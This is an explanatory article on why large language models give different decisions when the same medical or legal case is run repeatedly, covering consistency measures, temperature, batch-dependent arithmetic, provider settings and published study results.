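# Run-to-run inconsistency in high-stakes AI decisions

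## What it means for a model to disagree with itself

Run-to-run inconsistency is the tendency of an AI system to return different decisions when given exactly the same input more than once. This tendency is almost built into large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People now use these models to judge how soon a patient needs a doctor, which diagnosis fits a set of symptoms, and which side of a lawsuit has the better argument. The person affected usually gets one answer and cannot tell from it whether a second run would have produced a different one.

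A *case* is one input that needs a decision, such as a patient file or an insurance claim, repeated word for word each time. A *run* is one complete answer by the model to a case. A *flip* is a change of decision between two runs of the same case, and *run-to-run variance* is the spread of decisions across runs of the same case.

In a made-up example, a model has to rate a patient's file as urgent or non-urgent. The patient has chest pain and a normal heart tracing. Over a very large number of runs, the model returns "urgent" 70% of the time and "non-urgent" 30%.

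### From a case to a decision

A language model takes in text and gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities of each token coming next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* (Shyr, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes these steps for a medical readership. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw, and small differences in the hardware's arithmetic can also change the result.

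If the model had to answer in a single word, the 70/30 split would sit in one draw. Current models usually write out a long piece of reasoning first, and every token of it is a draw too. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) therefore treats a finished output as two parts, a reasoning trace $z$ and a final answer $a$. The probability of an answer to a case $x$ is the sum over every trace that could lead to it:

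$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, z)$$

Here $P(z \mid x)$ is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in the trace, each given the tokens before it. Suppose the reasoning about the chest-pain patient starts from the pain in three quarters of runs, and 90% of those runs end in "urgent". In the remaining quarter it starts from the normal heart tracing, and only 10% end in "urgent". The overall probability of "urgent" is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

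The probabilities $P(a \mid x)$, one for each possible decision, make up the *answer distribution*, and each run is one draw from it. A real model has too many possible traces to sum over directly, so researchers estimate the probabilities by running the case many times and counting how often each decision occurs.

Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, tracked how the distribution of a model's final answers changes as it reasons. They stopped a reasoning trace at successive points, sampled many continuations from each point, and recorded the final answers. In one trace, 12 was the most common answer at first, but 18 later overtook it. They call a run a "stochastic miss" if it ends on a wrong answer even though the right one was the most probable when the reasoning finished.

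Two runs of a model can reach opposite conclusions without either containing a visible error. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) asked three models to pick the winning party in 500 disputes distilled from US appeals cases on which the judges had split, and put each question to each model 20 times. A legal expert then read pairs of answers in which the same model had sided with opposite parties. The expert found no unsound legal analysis in any of them, so a reader who saw only one answer from a pair would have had no reason to object. The answers differed in how they weighed the same arguments, for instance on whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary.

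### Four things that look the same from outside

An answer distribution describes one case with the wording, model version and settings held fixed. Changing any of these may also change the decision, but that is a separate finding with different remedies.

If a nurse types "pain in the chest" where a colleague typed "chest pain" and the model's rating changes, the model is probably sensitive to wording. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a question of robustness, separate from consistency, which concerns repeated runs under identical conditions. The study measured robustness with five paraphrases of each task and consistency with five plain repetitions. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi, 2026) calls repetition the stricter test, since the prompt, data and system all stay fixed.

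A tester who runs each wording only once cannot distinguish a wording effect from run-to-run variation. Suppose both phrasings of the chest-pain file have the same 70/30 distribution of ratings, so wording makes no difference. The tester will still see two different ratings 42% of the time, and may well report a wording effect. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how much rephrasing changes benchmark scores, has this problem. It splits the variance in scores into parts due to item difficulty, the prompt and the run. With only one run per item and wording, the variance due to the run is counted in the other two parts, so the paper treats its estimate of the prompt effect as an upper bound.

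A model can give the same answer every time it receives the same prompt, yet give a different answer when the prompt is reworded. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 ten times to pick the top 20 genes from a fixed table of gene statistics. On the borderline version of this task, each model returned the same list in all ten runs. Riasat then compared the lists from two near-equivalent wordings of the request, using the Jaccard index (the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on either). The index was 1.00 for Claude, 0.74 for GPT-5.2 and 0.08 for Gemini, whose two lists were almost entirely different. Some of that difference may be legitimate, because one wording stressed statistical significance and the other stressed the size of the effect.

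**Disagreement between models.** In Riasat's borderline task, three models each gave the same answer on every run but contradicted one another. Gemini's gene list matched the statistical reference exactly, ChatGPT's overlapped with it slightly, and Claude's shared no gene with it. Two models can also agree on most cases while being inconsistent on different ones. In the legal study, pairs of models agreed on between 70% and 79% of answers, but one model's inconsistency on a question only weakly predicted another's (correlations of 0.12 to 0.18). Asking a second model is useful for many purposes, but it does not measure how consistent the first one is.

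A file rated urgent in May could be rated non-urgent in February because the vendor has updated the model. A test of run-to-run variance should therefore finish within a short period and log the exact model version. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration asks manufacturers to record any difference between the tested and released versions and assess its effect on safety and effectiveness.

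**Lack of confidence.** Confidence is how sure a model is of a single answer, while stability, as Blair-Stanek and Van Durme use the word, is how consistent its answers are over many calls. A model could rate the chest-pain file urgent on one run and non-urgent on the next, and attach "90% certain" to both. It could also hedge in every run and never change its rating. Whether variation across runs reliably indicates doubt is an empirical question that belongs with calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

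### Repeatability and reproducibility

Measurement specialists settled the vocabulary long ago. NIST's *TN 1297* (1994), the US standards agency's guide to measurement uncertainty, defines repeatability as the closeness of agreement between successive measurements of the same thing under the same conditions, including the same procedure, observer, instrument and location, and repetition over a short time. Reproducibility is the closeness of agreement under changed conditions, and a valid claim about reproducibility must specify which conditions changed.

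For a language model, repeatability conditions hold when the case, prompt, model version and settings all stay the same. Low repeatability means high run-to-run variance. "Reproducibility" is a much looser term that can cover a new prompt, a new server or a new month, so NIST's demand to name the change matters in practice. Shyr and colleagues change the prompt. They hold the model and the patient constant and compare five instructions, each calling for a different style of diagnostic reasoning, with 100 runs per combination. The FDA's draft guidance recommends evaluating both repeatability and reproducibility, when feasible and appropriate, to quantify the uncertainty in a device's output. An FDA agenda lists the guidance among those the agency has still to finalise.

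Factories have a standard design for separating the two, in which several inspectors each measure the same set of parts several times. *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage* (Franc, Hertelendy and colleagues, 2024) applied it to medicine, with 391 simulated disaster patients as the parts and nine prompts written by different physicians as the inspectors. Running every combination ten times through GPT-4 in September 2023 produced 35,190 triage decisions. Repeating the same prompt accounted for 14% of the overall variation, and switching between prompts for about 4%. Most of the rest came from real differences between patients, as it should. The model is old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the results show that rerunning can matter more than rewording, the reverse of what Riasat saw with Gemini.

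Newer models also differ in how their consistency across identical prompts compares with their consistency across reformulated ones. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) scored answers to 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu by their similarity in meaning. GPT-5's average similarity was 0.932 across identical prompts and 0.962 across reformulated ones. For Gemini 3 Flash, the study found no detectable difference between the two kinds of prompt.

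A model can appear steadier when the prompt changes than when it stays the same, if the answers are averaged first. Shyr and colleagues' reproducibility score compares the *average* answer under each prompt, and averaging removes most of the run-to-run scatter. If five prompts all gave the chest-pain file the same 70/30 split, such a score would be near perfect, even though any two individual runs would still conflict 42% of the time. A high score of this kind therefore doesn't show that a patient who gets one run would get the same answer from another.

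### Four measures of the spread

Researchers must decide when two outputs contain the same decision before they can count flips. This is easy when the outputs are "urgent" and "non-urgent", but with longer outputs the choice can change the result substantially. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) replayed clinical tasks in which a model files medical orders, and compared the orders across five identical runs. Two runs might file the same procedure code, one with the label "Orthopaedic surgical referral" and the other with "Orthopedic surgery referral". The study ignored such labels when comparing clinical content. Counting them would have raised the number of tasks with differing content from none to 10 of 21 for one model at one setting.

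A pass-or-fail verdict can also hide differences between runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran each task five times. For one of their models, at the higher of two temperatures, the orders differed between runs but the verdict stayed the same in 22 of the 43 tasks where the model ordered anything. In nearly all cases of this kind the verdict was a fail, so the model was failing in different ways.

Once the decisions are comparable, let $p_a$ be the probability of decision $a$ in the answer distribution. Four measures are in common use.

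*Modal share* is the fraction of runs that give the most common decision, $\max_a p_a$. For the chest-pain case it is 0.70. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme call it stability, and in their example 14 of 20 runs favor one party, which also gives 70%. Modal share is easy to explain, but it doesn't reflect how the remaining runs divide. A case that splits 70/15/15 among three triage levels has the same modal share as one that splits 70/30 between two.

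*Pairwise disagreement* is the chance that two runs drawn at random differ in their decision:

$$D = 1 - \sum_a p_a^2$$

With two possible decisions, this reduces to $2p(1-p)$, so the chest-pain case gives 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. This measure is the closest to what people mean when they ask whether a second patient with an identical file would get the same treatment. A similar concern appears in *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice Using Prompts*, a study of advice on when to seek care, which tested each case ten times because different users may receive different advice for the same input.

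*Differed at least once in K runs* is a yes-or-no verdict on a case: either all $K$ runs match or they do not. The probability of catching a difference is

$$1 - \sum_a p_a^K$$

Five runs of the chest-pain case all agree with probability $0.7^5 + 0.3^5 = 0.17$, so five runs expose it 83% of the time.

*Entropy*, $H = -\sum_a p_a \ln p_a$, is zero when one decision has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues convert it to $\exp(H)$, an effective number of answers. The chest-pain case has an entropy of 0.61, or about 1.84 effective answers, close to the maximum of two. The researchers object that entropy does not depend on *which* answers hold the probability. A file rated urgent in 70% of runs and a file rated non-urgent in 70% of runs have identical entropy. The other three measures have the same limitation. None of the four depends on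 whether the common answer is right, or on whether a flip moves a patient by one triage level or three.

Now take a second patient, whose file the model rates urgent in 95% of runs and non-urgent in 5%.

| Measure | 70/30 case | 95/5 case |
|---|---|---|
| Modal share | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Pairwise disagreement | 0.42 | 0.095 |
| Entropy | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Effective number of answers | 1.84 | 1.22 |
| Chance of a difference in 3 runs | 63% | 14% |
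| Chance of a difference in 5 runs | 83% | 23% |
| Chance of a difference in 10 runs | 97% | 40% |
| Chance of a difference in 20 runs | 99.9% | 64% |

An evaluator who does only five runs will miss the second case more than three-quarters of the time. If all five answers match and the evaluator calls the model consistent on that file, they may have stopped too early.

The lower half of the table also shows why "at least once" rates can't be compared between studies that use different numbers of runs. If two teams tested the same model on the same set of 95/5 cases, one with five runs and the other with twenty, the first would report that 23% of cases were unstable and the second 64%. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that their own "at least once" rate can only rise as the number of runs grows, so they also report pairwise disagreement. In one of their tests, half of the tasks with orders (10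 of 20) diverged at least once in five runs, while the pairwise figure was 0.29.

The expected value of pairwise disagreement is the same for any number of runs, as long as there are at least two and the calculation uses actual pairs. Bagal and colleagues give the general method, which is to compare every run with every other and take the mean. If four of five runs return "urgent", four of the ten pairs conflict, and the estimate is 0.40. Putting the observed shares into $2p(1-p)$ instead gives 0.32, which is too low, and the shortfall is largest when there are few runs.

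Using only a few runs inflates some published consistency scores. Rabanser and colleagues report outcome consistency as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the observed success rate on a task. That equals one minus twice the rate at which pairs of runs disagree on success or failure, so a true 70/30 split should score 0.16. When calculated from the observed shares in five runs, the score will average about 0.33 instead. To recover the pairwise rate, a reader has to subtract the score from one, halve the result, and multiply by $K/(K-1)$, where $K$ is the number of runs. For five runs, this factor is 5/4.

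With three runs and two possible decisions, either all three runs match or exactly two of the three pairs conflict. The pairwise disagreement rate is therefore two thirds of the "at least once" rate, the share of cases in which the runs don't all match. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) reports both rates. Its agents analysed each simulated data sample three times, reaching a yes-or-no conclusion each time. Averaged over two conditions, the three runs failed to match in 17.5% of samples for Opus, 22.5% for Sol and 30% for Terra, giving pairwise rates of 12%, 15% and 20%. A reader who compared Terra's 30% with a pairwise rate of 20% from another paper could wrongly conclude that Terra was less consistent, although the two figures describe the same level of disagreement.

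A pairwise average doesn't show how disagreement is spread across cases. A figure of 0.095 could come from a set in which every case splits 95/5, or from one in which 19% of cases are coin tosses and the rest never change. Over twenty runs, the decision would change at least once in 64% of the cases in the first set and 19% in the second. This is a good reason to publish the "at least once" rate as well, along with the number of runs. The pairwise rate is the one to use for comparing studies with different numbers of runs, as long as their cases are of a similar kind.

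## Where the variation comes from: temperature, arithmetic and server load

A 70/30 split on the chest-pain file can come from sampling or from rounding in the hardware. Sampling is the random draw of each token, and users can sometimes reduce the variation it causes by lowering the temperature setting. Rounding can change an answer even when the software draws nothing at random, and its effect depends mostly on how the provider runs its servers.

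### What temperature does to the probabilities

Let $s_i$ be the model's raw score for each possible next token $i$. The software divides every score by the temperature $T$, then turns the results into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between scores, so the leading token gains probability at the expense of the others. A temperature above 1 narrows the gaps. With only two candidates, whose scores differ by $\Delta$, the leader's probability is $1/(1+e^{-\Delta/T})$.

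Suppose the model has to rate the chest-pain file in one word, and "urgent" scores 0.85 higher than "non-urgent". At temperature 1, the probability of "urgent" is 0.70. At 0.5, the gap doubles to 1.7 and the probability rises to 0.85. At 0.2, the gap is 4.25 and the probability is 0.99. Pairwise disagreement falls from 0.42 to 0.26 and then to 0.03. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "urgent" approaches 1. At exactly zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead takes the top-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

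In the two-answer example, lowering the temperature only makes the leading answer more common, and that answer may be wrong. Readers can easily conclude that a low temperature makes a model more accurate, because most documentation, as a University of New Mexico teaching page notes, presents temperature as a dial between precision and creativity, with low settings for factual work. If the chest-pain patient could safely wait, the correct rating would appear in 30% of runs at temperature 1, 15% at 0.5, 1% at 0.2 and none at 0. Someone who ran the file ten times at temperature 1 would probably see that the rating was in doubt, but at temperature 0 they would get the same wrong rating every time.

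### Temperature when the model reasons first

The two-answer picture fits a model that replies in one word. When a model reasons first, temperature also affects every token of the reasoning. Lowering the temperature favors the most likely token at each step, but the resulting reasoning does not always lead to the most likely decision.

For another made-up patient, the model opens its reasoning with the normal heart tracing in 40% of runs, the pain in 30%, and the family history in 30%. Runs that open with the tracing end in "non-urgent" 90% of the time, and all other runs end in "urgent" 90% of the time. At temperature 1, the probability of "urgent" is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.58. Greedy decoding takes the most common opening, the tracing, and then the most common verdict after it, so it returns "non-urgent" on every run, even though that is the answer in only 42% of runs at temperature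 1.

The table shows what happens in between, treating the opening and the verdict as one draw each.

| Temperature | Opens with the tracing | Ends in "urgent" | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 58% | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 47% | 53% | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 68% | 32% | 0.44 |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 |

Halving the temperature makes this model very slightly less consistent, because it brings the two decisions closer to an even split. By 0.2, the majority decision has changed from "urgent" to "non-urgent". A vote over many runs at temperature 1 would return "urgent", while a single run at temperature 0 would return "non-urgent", and neither output would reveal the conflict. The example is contrived, but it requires only one common line of reasoning that leads to one decision and several rarer ones that lead to the other.

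### Low temperatures in medical tests

Jarrett, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy*, gave GPT-4o each of four emergency cases 250 times at each of five temperatures from 0 to 1. Every answer had to list exactly three diagnoses, with the most likely first. They then repeated the series with the physical examination removed from the cases, for a total of 10,000 answers.

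With the examination included, the first diagnosis was correct in every run at temperature 0 and in 89.4% of runs at temperature 1. Most of the drop came from the case of ascending cholangitis (a bile duct infection), where accuracy fell to 70.4%. Accuracy on the carbon monoxide poisoning case stayed at 100% throughout. The model's leading answer was right in all four cases, so lowering the temperature could only improve accuracy.

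Without the examination, the leading answer was wrong in two of the four cases. For myxedema coma, a life-threatening thyroid failure, GPT-4o put the correct diagnosis first in no runs at temperature 0 and in 9.2% at temperature 1. But its list of three included the correct diagnosis in every run at temperature 0 and in 82.8% at temperature 1, so a doctor who read the whole list would have been better off with the lower setting. For cholangitis, the correct diagnosis never appeared at any temperature. Averaged over the four cases, the first diagnosis was right 50% of the time at temperature 0 and 48% at temperature 1, so the large advantage of a low temperature had almost disappeared.

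GPT-4o named an average of 4.5 different diagnoses per case at temperature 0 and 26.25 at temperature 1. Each answer lists three diagnoses, so three is the lowest possible count. At temperature 0, only the myxedema coma case had a count of three. The other cases had counts of four, five and six, so their lists still changed between runs with sampling turned off.

Jarrett and colleagues recommend a low temperature for clinical notes and decision support, where repeatability matters most. When a doctor wants a broader range of possibilities, they suggest structured prompts or combining several samples, and advise against simply raising the temperature. The advice is sensible for the model they tested, but the evidence is narrow. They chose cases with a single unambiguous diagnosis, used one 2024 version of one model, and did not test reasoning models. They ran each of their four cases 250 times,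 which gives precise figures for those cases but little evidence about others.

A second medical study suggests that small differences between very low temperatures have little effect on short answers. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, asked ten model configurations for a single psychiatric diagnosis on each of 1,152 invented patient descriptions. They used a temperature of 0.1 because several providers do not guarantee repeatable output even at 0. As a check, they ran 192 of the descriptions through eight of the configurations at both 0 and 0.1. The diagnoses agreed in 97.5% of the 1,536 pairs.

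The remaining 2.5%, about 38 pairs, cannot all be attributed to temperature. Each pair compares one run at 0 with one run at 0.1, and two runs at the same setting might have disagreed nearly as often. The overall figure also makes the models look more consistent than they are, because half of the descriptions were textbook anorexia, which almost every run diagnosed correctly. If nearly all the disagreements fell in the ambiguous half, the rate there was about 5%. Most of the models also had to reply with only a diagnosis, in at most 50 tokens, which left little room for two runs to differ.

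### Why temperature 0 still varies

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, warned in an older version of its documentation that results would not be fully deterministic even at a temperature of 0.0. Decoding at that temperature is greedy and involves no random draw, so the same scores always give the same text, and any variation must come from changes in the scores.

In September 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, showed that the usual explanation for run-to-run variation misses the main cause. That explanation was that a graphics processor (GPU) does many sums in parallel and combines them in whatever order they finish. The company multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got the same result each time, down to the last bit. Running a language model to produce text normally involves no operation whose result depends on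 which processor core finishes first. The variation instead comes from a chain of four causes.

**Rounding makes the order of addition matter.** Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of significant digits. A machine that keeps three digits can get two different totals for 1230 + 4 + 4. If it starts with 1230 + 4, it rounds 1234 back to 1230, then loses the second 4 the same way. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then rounds 1238 to 1240. Real hardware keeps more digits but has the same problem. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

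**The order of addition depends on the batch size.** A server processes several users' requests together in a batch because this is faster. In a large batch, each processor core can add up one request's sum in order. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits a single sum among several cores and then combines the partial totals, which adds the same numbers in a different order. This affects a language model's normalization, matrix multiplication and attention (the step that relates each token to the ones before it). In attention, the order can also depend on how the server divides a long input.

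**The batch size depends on how many requests other users send.** A file that a hospital submits at three in the morning may share a batch with a handful of requests, and one submitted at noon with many more. The hospital can't see or control the batch size. The server is deterministic in the sense that the same batch always gives the same output, but no user controls the whole batch. The problem also occurs on chips other than GPUs.

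**A tiny change in a score can change a token.** Rounding can change which token the model picks when the top scores are nearly tied, but not when the gap is 0.85. Once one token differs, the model computes every later token from a different text. Suppose, for illustration, that one token in 10,000 is close enough to a tie to switch. A ten-token answer would then change in about 0.1% of runs, and a 5,000-token reasoning trace in about 39%, though the decision may stay the same. This example shows why a bare diagnosis at temperature 0 can look almost perfectly repeatable while a long chain of reasoning does not.

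To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to the open model Qwen3-235B at temperature 0. It got 80 different completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", both of which are true. The test counted differences in text, and the request didn't call for a decision, so the result doesn't show how often a decision would change. For example, 80 different versions of a triage report could all end in the same rating.

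Server load may not be the only cause in commercial services. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) also points to providers sending requests to different kinds of hardware. This is plausible because the same calculation can give different results on a different GPU or software version. The paper didn't test this explanation, and outside users can't easily test it either.

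### Making the arithmetic repeatable

The remedy is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. For matrix multiplication, this means dividing the work the same way for every batch, even when another way would be faster. Attention is harder because a long text has to be split across several cores, and software normally chooses the number of pieces that will keep the cores busy. Thinking Machines Lab instead fixed the size of each piece, so a text of 1,000 tokens always splits into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these changes, all 1,000 completions about Feynman were identical.

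The deterministic software is slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. An improvement to the attention step cut that to 42 seconds, still 62% longer than with the ordinary software.

Other engineers soon reduced the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes how the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running models on a server, adopted the method with an average slowdown of 34%, and a range of 24% to 46% across the two faster versions of the attention software. The workloads were different, so the improvement on 62% is only approximate. Each set of 50 trials produced up to 18 different outputs in ordinary mode, but exactly one in deterministic mode.

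SGLang also makes runs repeatable above temperature 0 with a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of "random" numbers a program generates. The software adds one of these random numbers to each token's temperature-adjusted score and picks the token with the highest total. It draws the numbers from the Gumbel distribution, which makes each token's chance of being picked exactly equal to its softmax probability. The same input and seed always produce the same token, and changing the seed gives a new random draw.

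LMSYS recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility because of the slowdown. At the time, it worked only for dense models, which use all of their parameters for every token, and not for the mixture-of-experts designs of many large open models. An insurer that runs its own model on a few thousand claims a day may find a third more computing time acceptable in exchange for repeatable output, but a company that serves millions of chat users has much less reason to accept it.

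### Which providers still offer the settings

Most organizations send their requests to a provider's server and can change only the settings the provider offers. Some leading providers have been removing these settings.

Anthropic's guide to Claude Opus 5 states that, as on Opus 4.7, any request with a non-default temperature returns an error. So does any request with a non-default top_p or top_k, two settings that limit sampling to the most likely tokens. Anthropic applies the same restrictions to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to many providers, documents the same error for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists the differences from Opus 5 and does not mention restoring the temperature setting, so the restriction presumably still applies.

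Users of these models can instead set "effort", which controls how much the model reasons, not how random each draw is. Anthropic's older documentation gave the default temperature as 1.0. If that is still the default, users of these Claude models cannot make sampling less random.

In OpenAI's GPT-5 series, whether developers can change the temperature depends on whether the model reasons. GPT-5 mini accepted only the default temperature of 1, according to an error message quoted in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on the company's developer forum. Later models in the series relaxed this. Braintrust, which makes tools for testing AI applications, advises developers to set a temperature on GPT-5.1 and later only when the reasoning effort is "none". That is the default for GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, and another forum thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, lists temperature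 as available at that setting. A hospital using one of these later models can therefore set a low temperature or use step-by-step reasoning, but not both. This advice covers the GPT-5 series, so anyone using GPT-6 should check it with a test request first.

Seed settings are less common now, but Cohere still offers both a seed and a temperature, and its documentation includes an example for a model from May 2026. The company warns that model updates may invalidate a seed. The Amazon service that Palacios and colleagues used to access eight models had no seed setting.

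A temperature setting can also fail without producing an error. OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests on to many models, ignores any temperature sent to Claude Sonnet 5, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. Agno, a toolkit for building AI agents, had a bug that treated a temperature of 0 for Claude as blank, so those requests ran at a default near 1.0. McCalla and colleagues found a temperature error in their own script for the two Claude models and had to collect those answers again. A report that a system "ran at temperature 0" may therefore describe only the setting someone entered. It is safer to check that the provider received the setting, and to rerun some cases regardless.

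Palacios and colleagues encountered the restriction while testing how well language models remove names, dates and other identifying details from the notes of children with cancer. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected the temperature setting, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 0. The researchers ran their best methods five times each on ten notes and scored them with F1, which combines the share of identifiers removed with the share of removals that were correct. Sonnet alone scored between 0.905 and 0.910, with a standard deviation of 0.002. A two-stage method, in which Sonnet removed the details and Opus restored anything removed by mistake, scored between 0.890 and 0.942, with a standard deviation of 0.018. The number of wrong removals ranged from 116 to 327 per run.

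Palacios and colleagues say that losing the temperature setting only partly explains the ninefold difference, and their other results support this. Another two-stage method used Sonnet for both stages, and its F1 had a standard deviation of 0.043 over three runs on the full set of notes, so a second stage can evidently add a lot of variation by itself. Palacios and colleagues also attribute all the remaining variation to the provider's infrastructure. This seems too strong for Opus, which was probably still sampling at its default temperature.

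Sonnet's 0.002 doesn't rule out many differences between runs on individual identifiers. F1 is calculated over all 1,758 identifiers together, so if one run misses a name that another catches, and the reverse happens elsewhere, the score barely changes.

### Determinism and stability

A system is deterministic if the same input and settings always give the same output. It is stable if small, irrelevant changes to the input don't change the decision. Fixing a seed or using greedy decoding on suitable software can make a system deterministic, but neither guarantees that it will be stable.

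Suppose the one-word rating of the chest-pain file is run at temperature 1 with a fixed seed that generates the number 0.72. The software returns "urgent" whenever this number is below the probability of "urgent", which is 0.70, so the patient is rated non-urgent on every run even though "urgent" is the more probable answer. A second file differs only in that the nurse wrote "65 y/o" instead of "65-year-old", which raises the probability to 0.73. With the same seed, the second patient is rated urgent on every run. Rerunning either file would show perfect consistency. Most other seeds would give the two patients the same rating, but two seeds chosen at random would disagree on the first file 42% of the time. Fixing the seed removes the variation between runs, but the answers still vary between seeds, with the same 70/30 distribution.

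Greedy decoding uses no random seed, but it can turn a negligible difference between two files into opposite outcomes. For example, "urgent" might score 0.01 more than "non-urgent" in one patient's file and 0.01 less in another's. At temperature 1, the model rates the first patient urgent in 50.25% of runs and the second in 49.75%, so their chances are practically the same. At temperature 0, assuming repeatable arithmetic, it rates the first patient urgent in every run and the second in none.

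A repetition test can miss bias, as the eating-disorder study shows. Its descriptions came in matched pairs that had the same clinical text but differed in one fact about the patient's background, such as race or income. On the ambiguous descriptions, the models diagnosed major depression in 24.8% of answers about White patients, 62% about Black patients and 71% about Latine patients. All ten configurations were more likely to diagnose depression in Black patients than in White ones. McCalla and colleagues had set the temperature to 0.1 so that such differences would not come from chance, and the 97.5% agreement with temperature 0 suggests that they mostly succeeded. The differences are consistent in direction, so they are bias rather than noise. An auditor who reran one patient's file would have seen the same diagnosis nearly every time, and would have needed the other half of the pair to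 find the bias.

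## How often models change their judgement of the same case

In recent tests, the chance that two runs of the same case reach different decisions has ranged from almost zero to about 15%. This depends as much on the task as on the model. Models change their advice about how urgently to see a doctor more often than their textbook diagnoses, which rarely change. One model, now two years old, had a much higher figure of 50% on legal questions, but that is the share of questions on which even one run in twenty differed.

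### Close legal disputes

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme gave each of their 500 appeals disputes to three models from autumn 2024, 20 times per model at temperature 0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed its choice of winner at least once on 10.6% of the disputes, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%.

About half of Gemini's questions were unstable, but a second run would change fewer than half of its verdicts, because a question counts as unstable even if only one of its 20 runs differs from the rest. In that case, 19 of the 190 possible pairs of runs conflict, or 10%. If the runs split ten to ten, 100 pairs conflict, or 53%. Every unstable question falls within this range, and stable questions have no conflicting pairs. Across all questions, two runs therefore disagreed between 1% and 6% of the time for Claude, 4% and 23% for GPT-4o, and 5% and 27% for Gemini. Nearly all 20 runs agreed on a disproportionate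 number of GPT-4o's and Gemini's unstable questions, so their true rates were probably well below the upper limits.

The questions were also unusually hard. All came from split decisions, and Blair-Stanek and Van Durme left out short opinions because these are often decided on simple procedural points. OpenAI's o1 condensed each case to five paragraphs, with instructions to argue both sides equally strongly and not hint at the result. The three models agreed with the real court between 46% and 54% of the time, close to chance. Models would presumably change their answers far less often on questions with a settled answer.

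The researchers also put 50 of the questions to o1, a reasoning model whose temperature OpenAI fixes at 1.0. It changed its answer at least once on 28% of them (±12 points), compared with 43% for GPT-4o on the full set. The difference is barely significant, but it suggests that one model can be more consistent at temperature 1 than another is at temperature 0. Longer reasoning may help a model reach the same conclusion each time, though the researchers couldn't test this on a closed model.

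Two legal studies from 2026 set different tasks, so neither shows directly whether newer models are steadier on close disputes. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) asked models to label legal documents. Gemini 3.5 Flash made 30 labelling decisions three times in each of four formats, and its pairwise disagreement ranged from 0% to 10% depending on the format. The differences between formats may be chance, because a single unstable label adds at least two percentage points to the rate. The study also tested TypeSafe's Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Jev's pairwise disagreement was between 2% and 4%.

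Runs can differ in more ways when the output is longer. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) used a language model to list the legal issues and related citations in 50 court judgments, then repeated the process at temperature 0 with the same seed. The two runs matched with an F1 of 78% on issues and 73% on citations. Human annotators matched the model about equally well, at 73% to 84% on issues and 74% to 75% on citations. A missing issue isn't necessarily a changed decision, but a lawyer would have received noticeably different lists from the two runs.

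### Decisions in hospital

In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) gave four short scenarios to six models, five times each. Each scenario called for an everyday ward decision with no single correct answer, such as whether to transfuse a patient with borderline hemoglobin. The models were GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenEvidence, a specialist medical system.

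In a post for Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, the researchers write that they half expected the models to differ from one another, since six doctors would probably differ too. They were more surprised that the models often changed their own recommendations when given an identical prompt. OpenEvidence was the most consistent. The study covered only four scenarios and five runs, so it shows that models can change their recommendations in ordinary ward decisions, but not how often they do.

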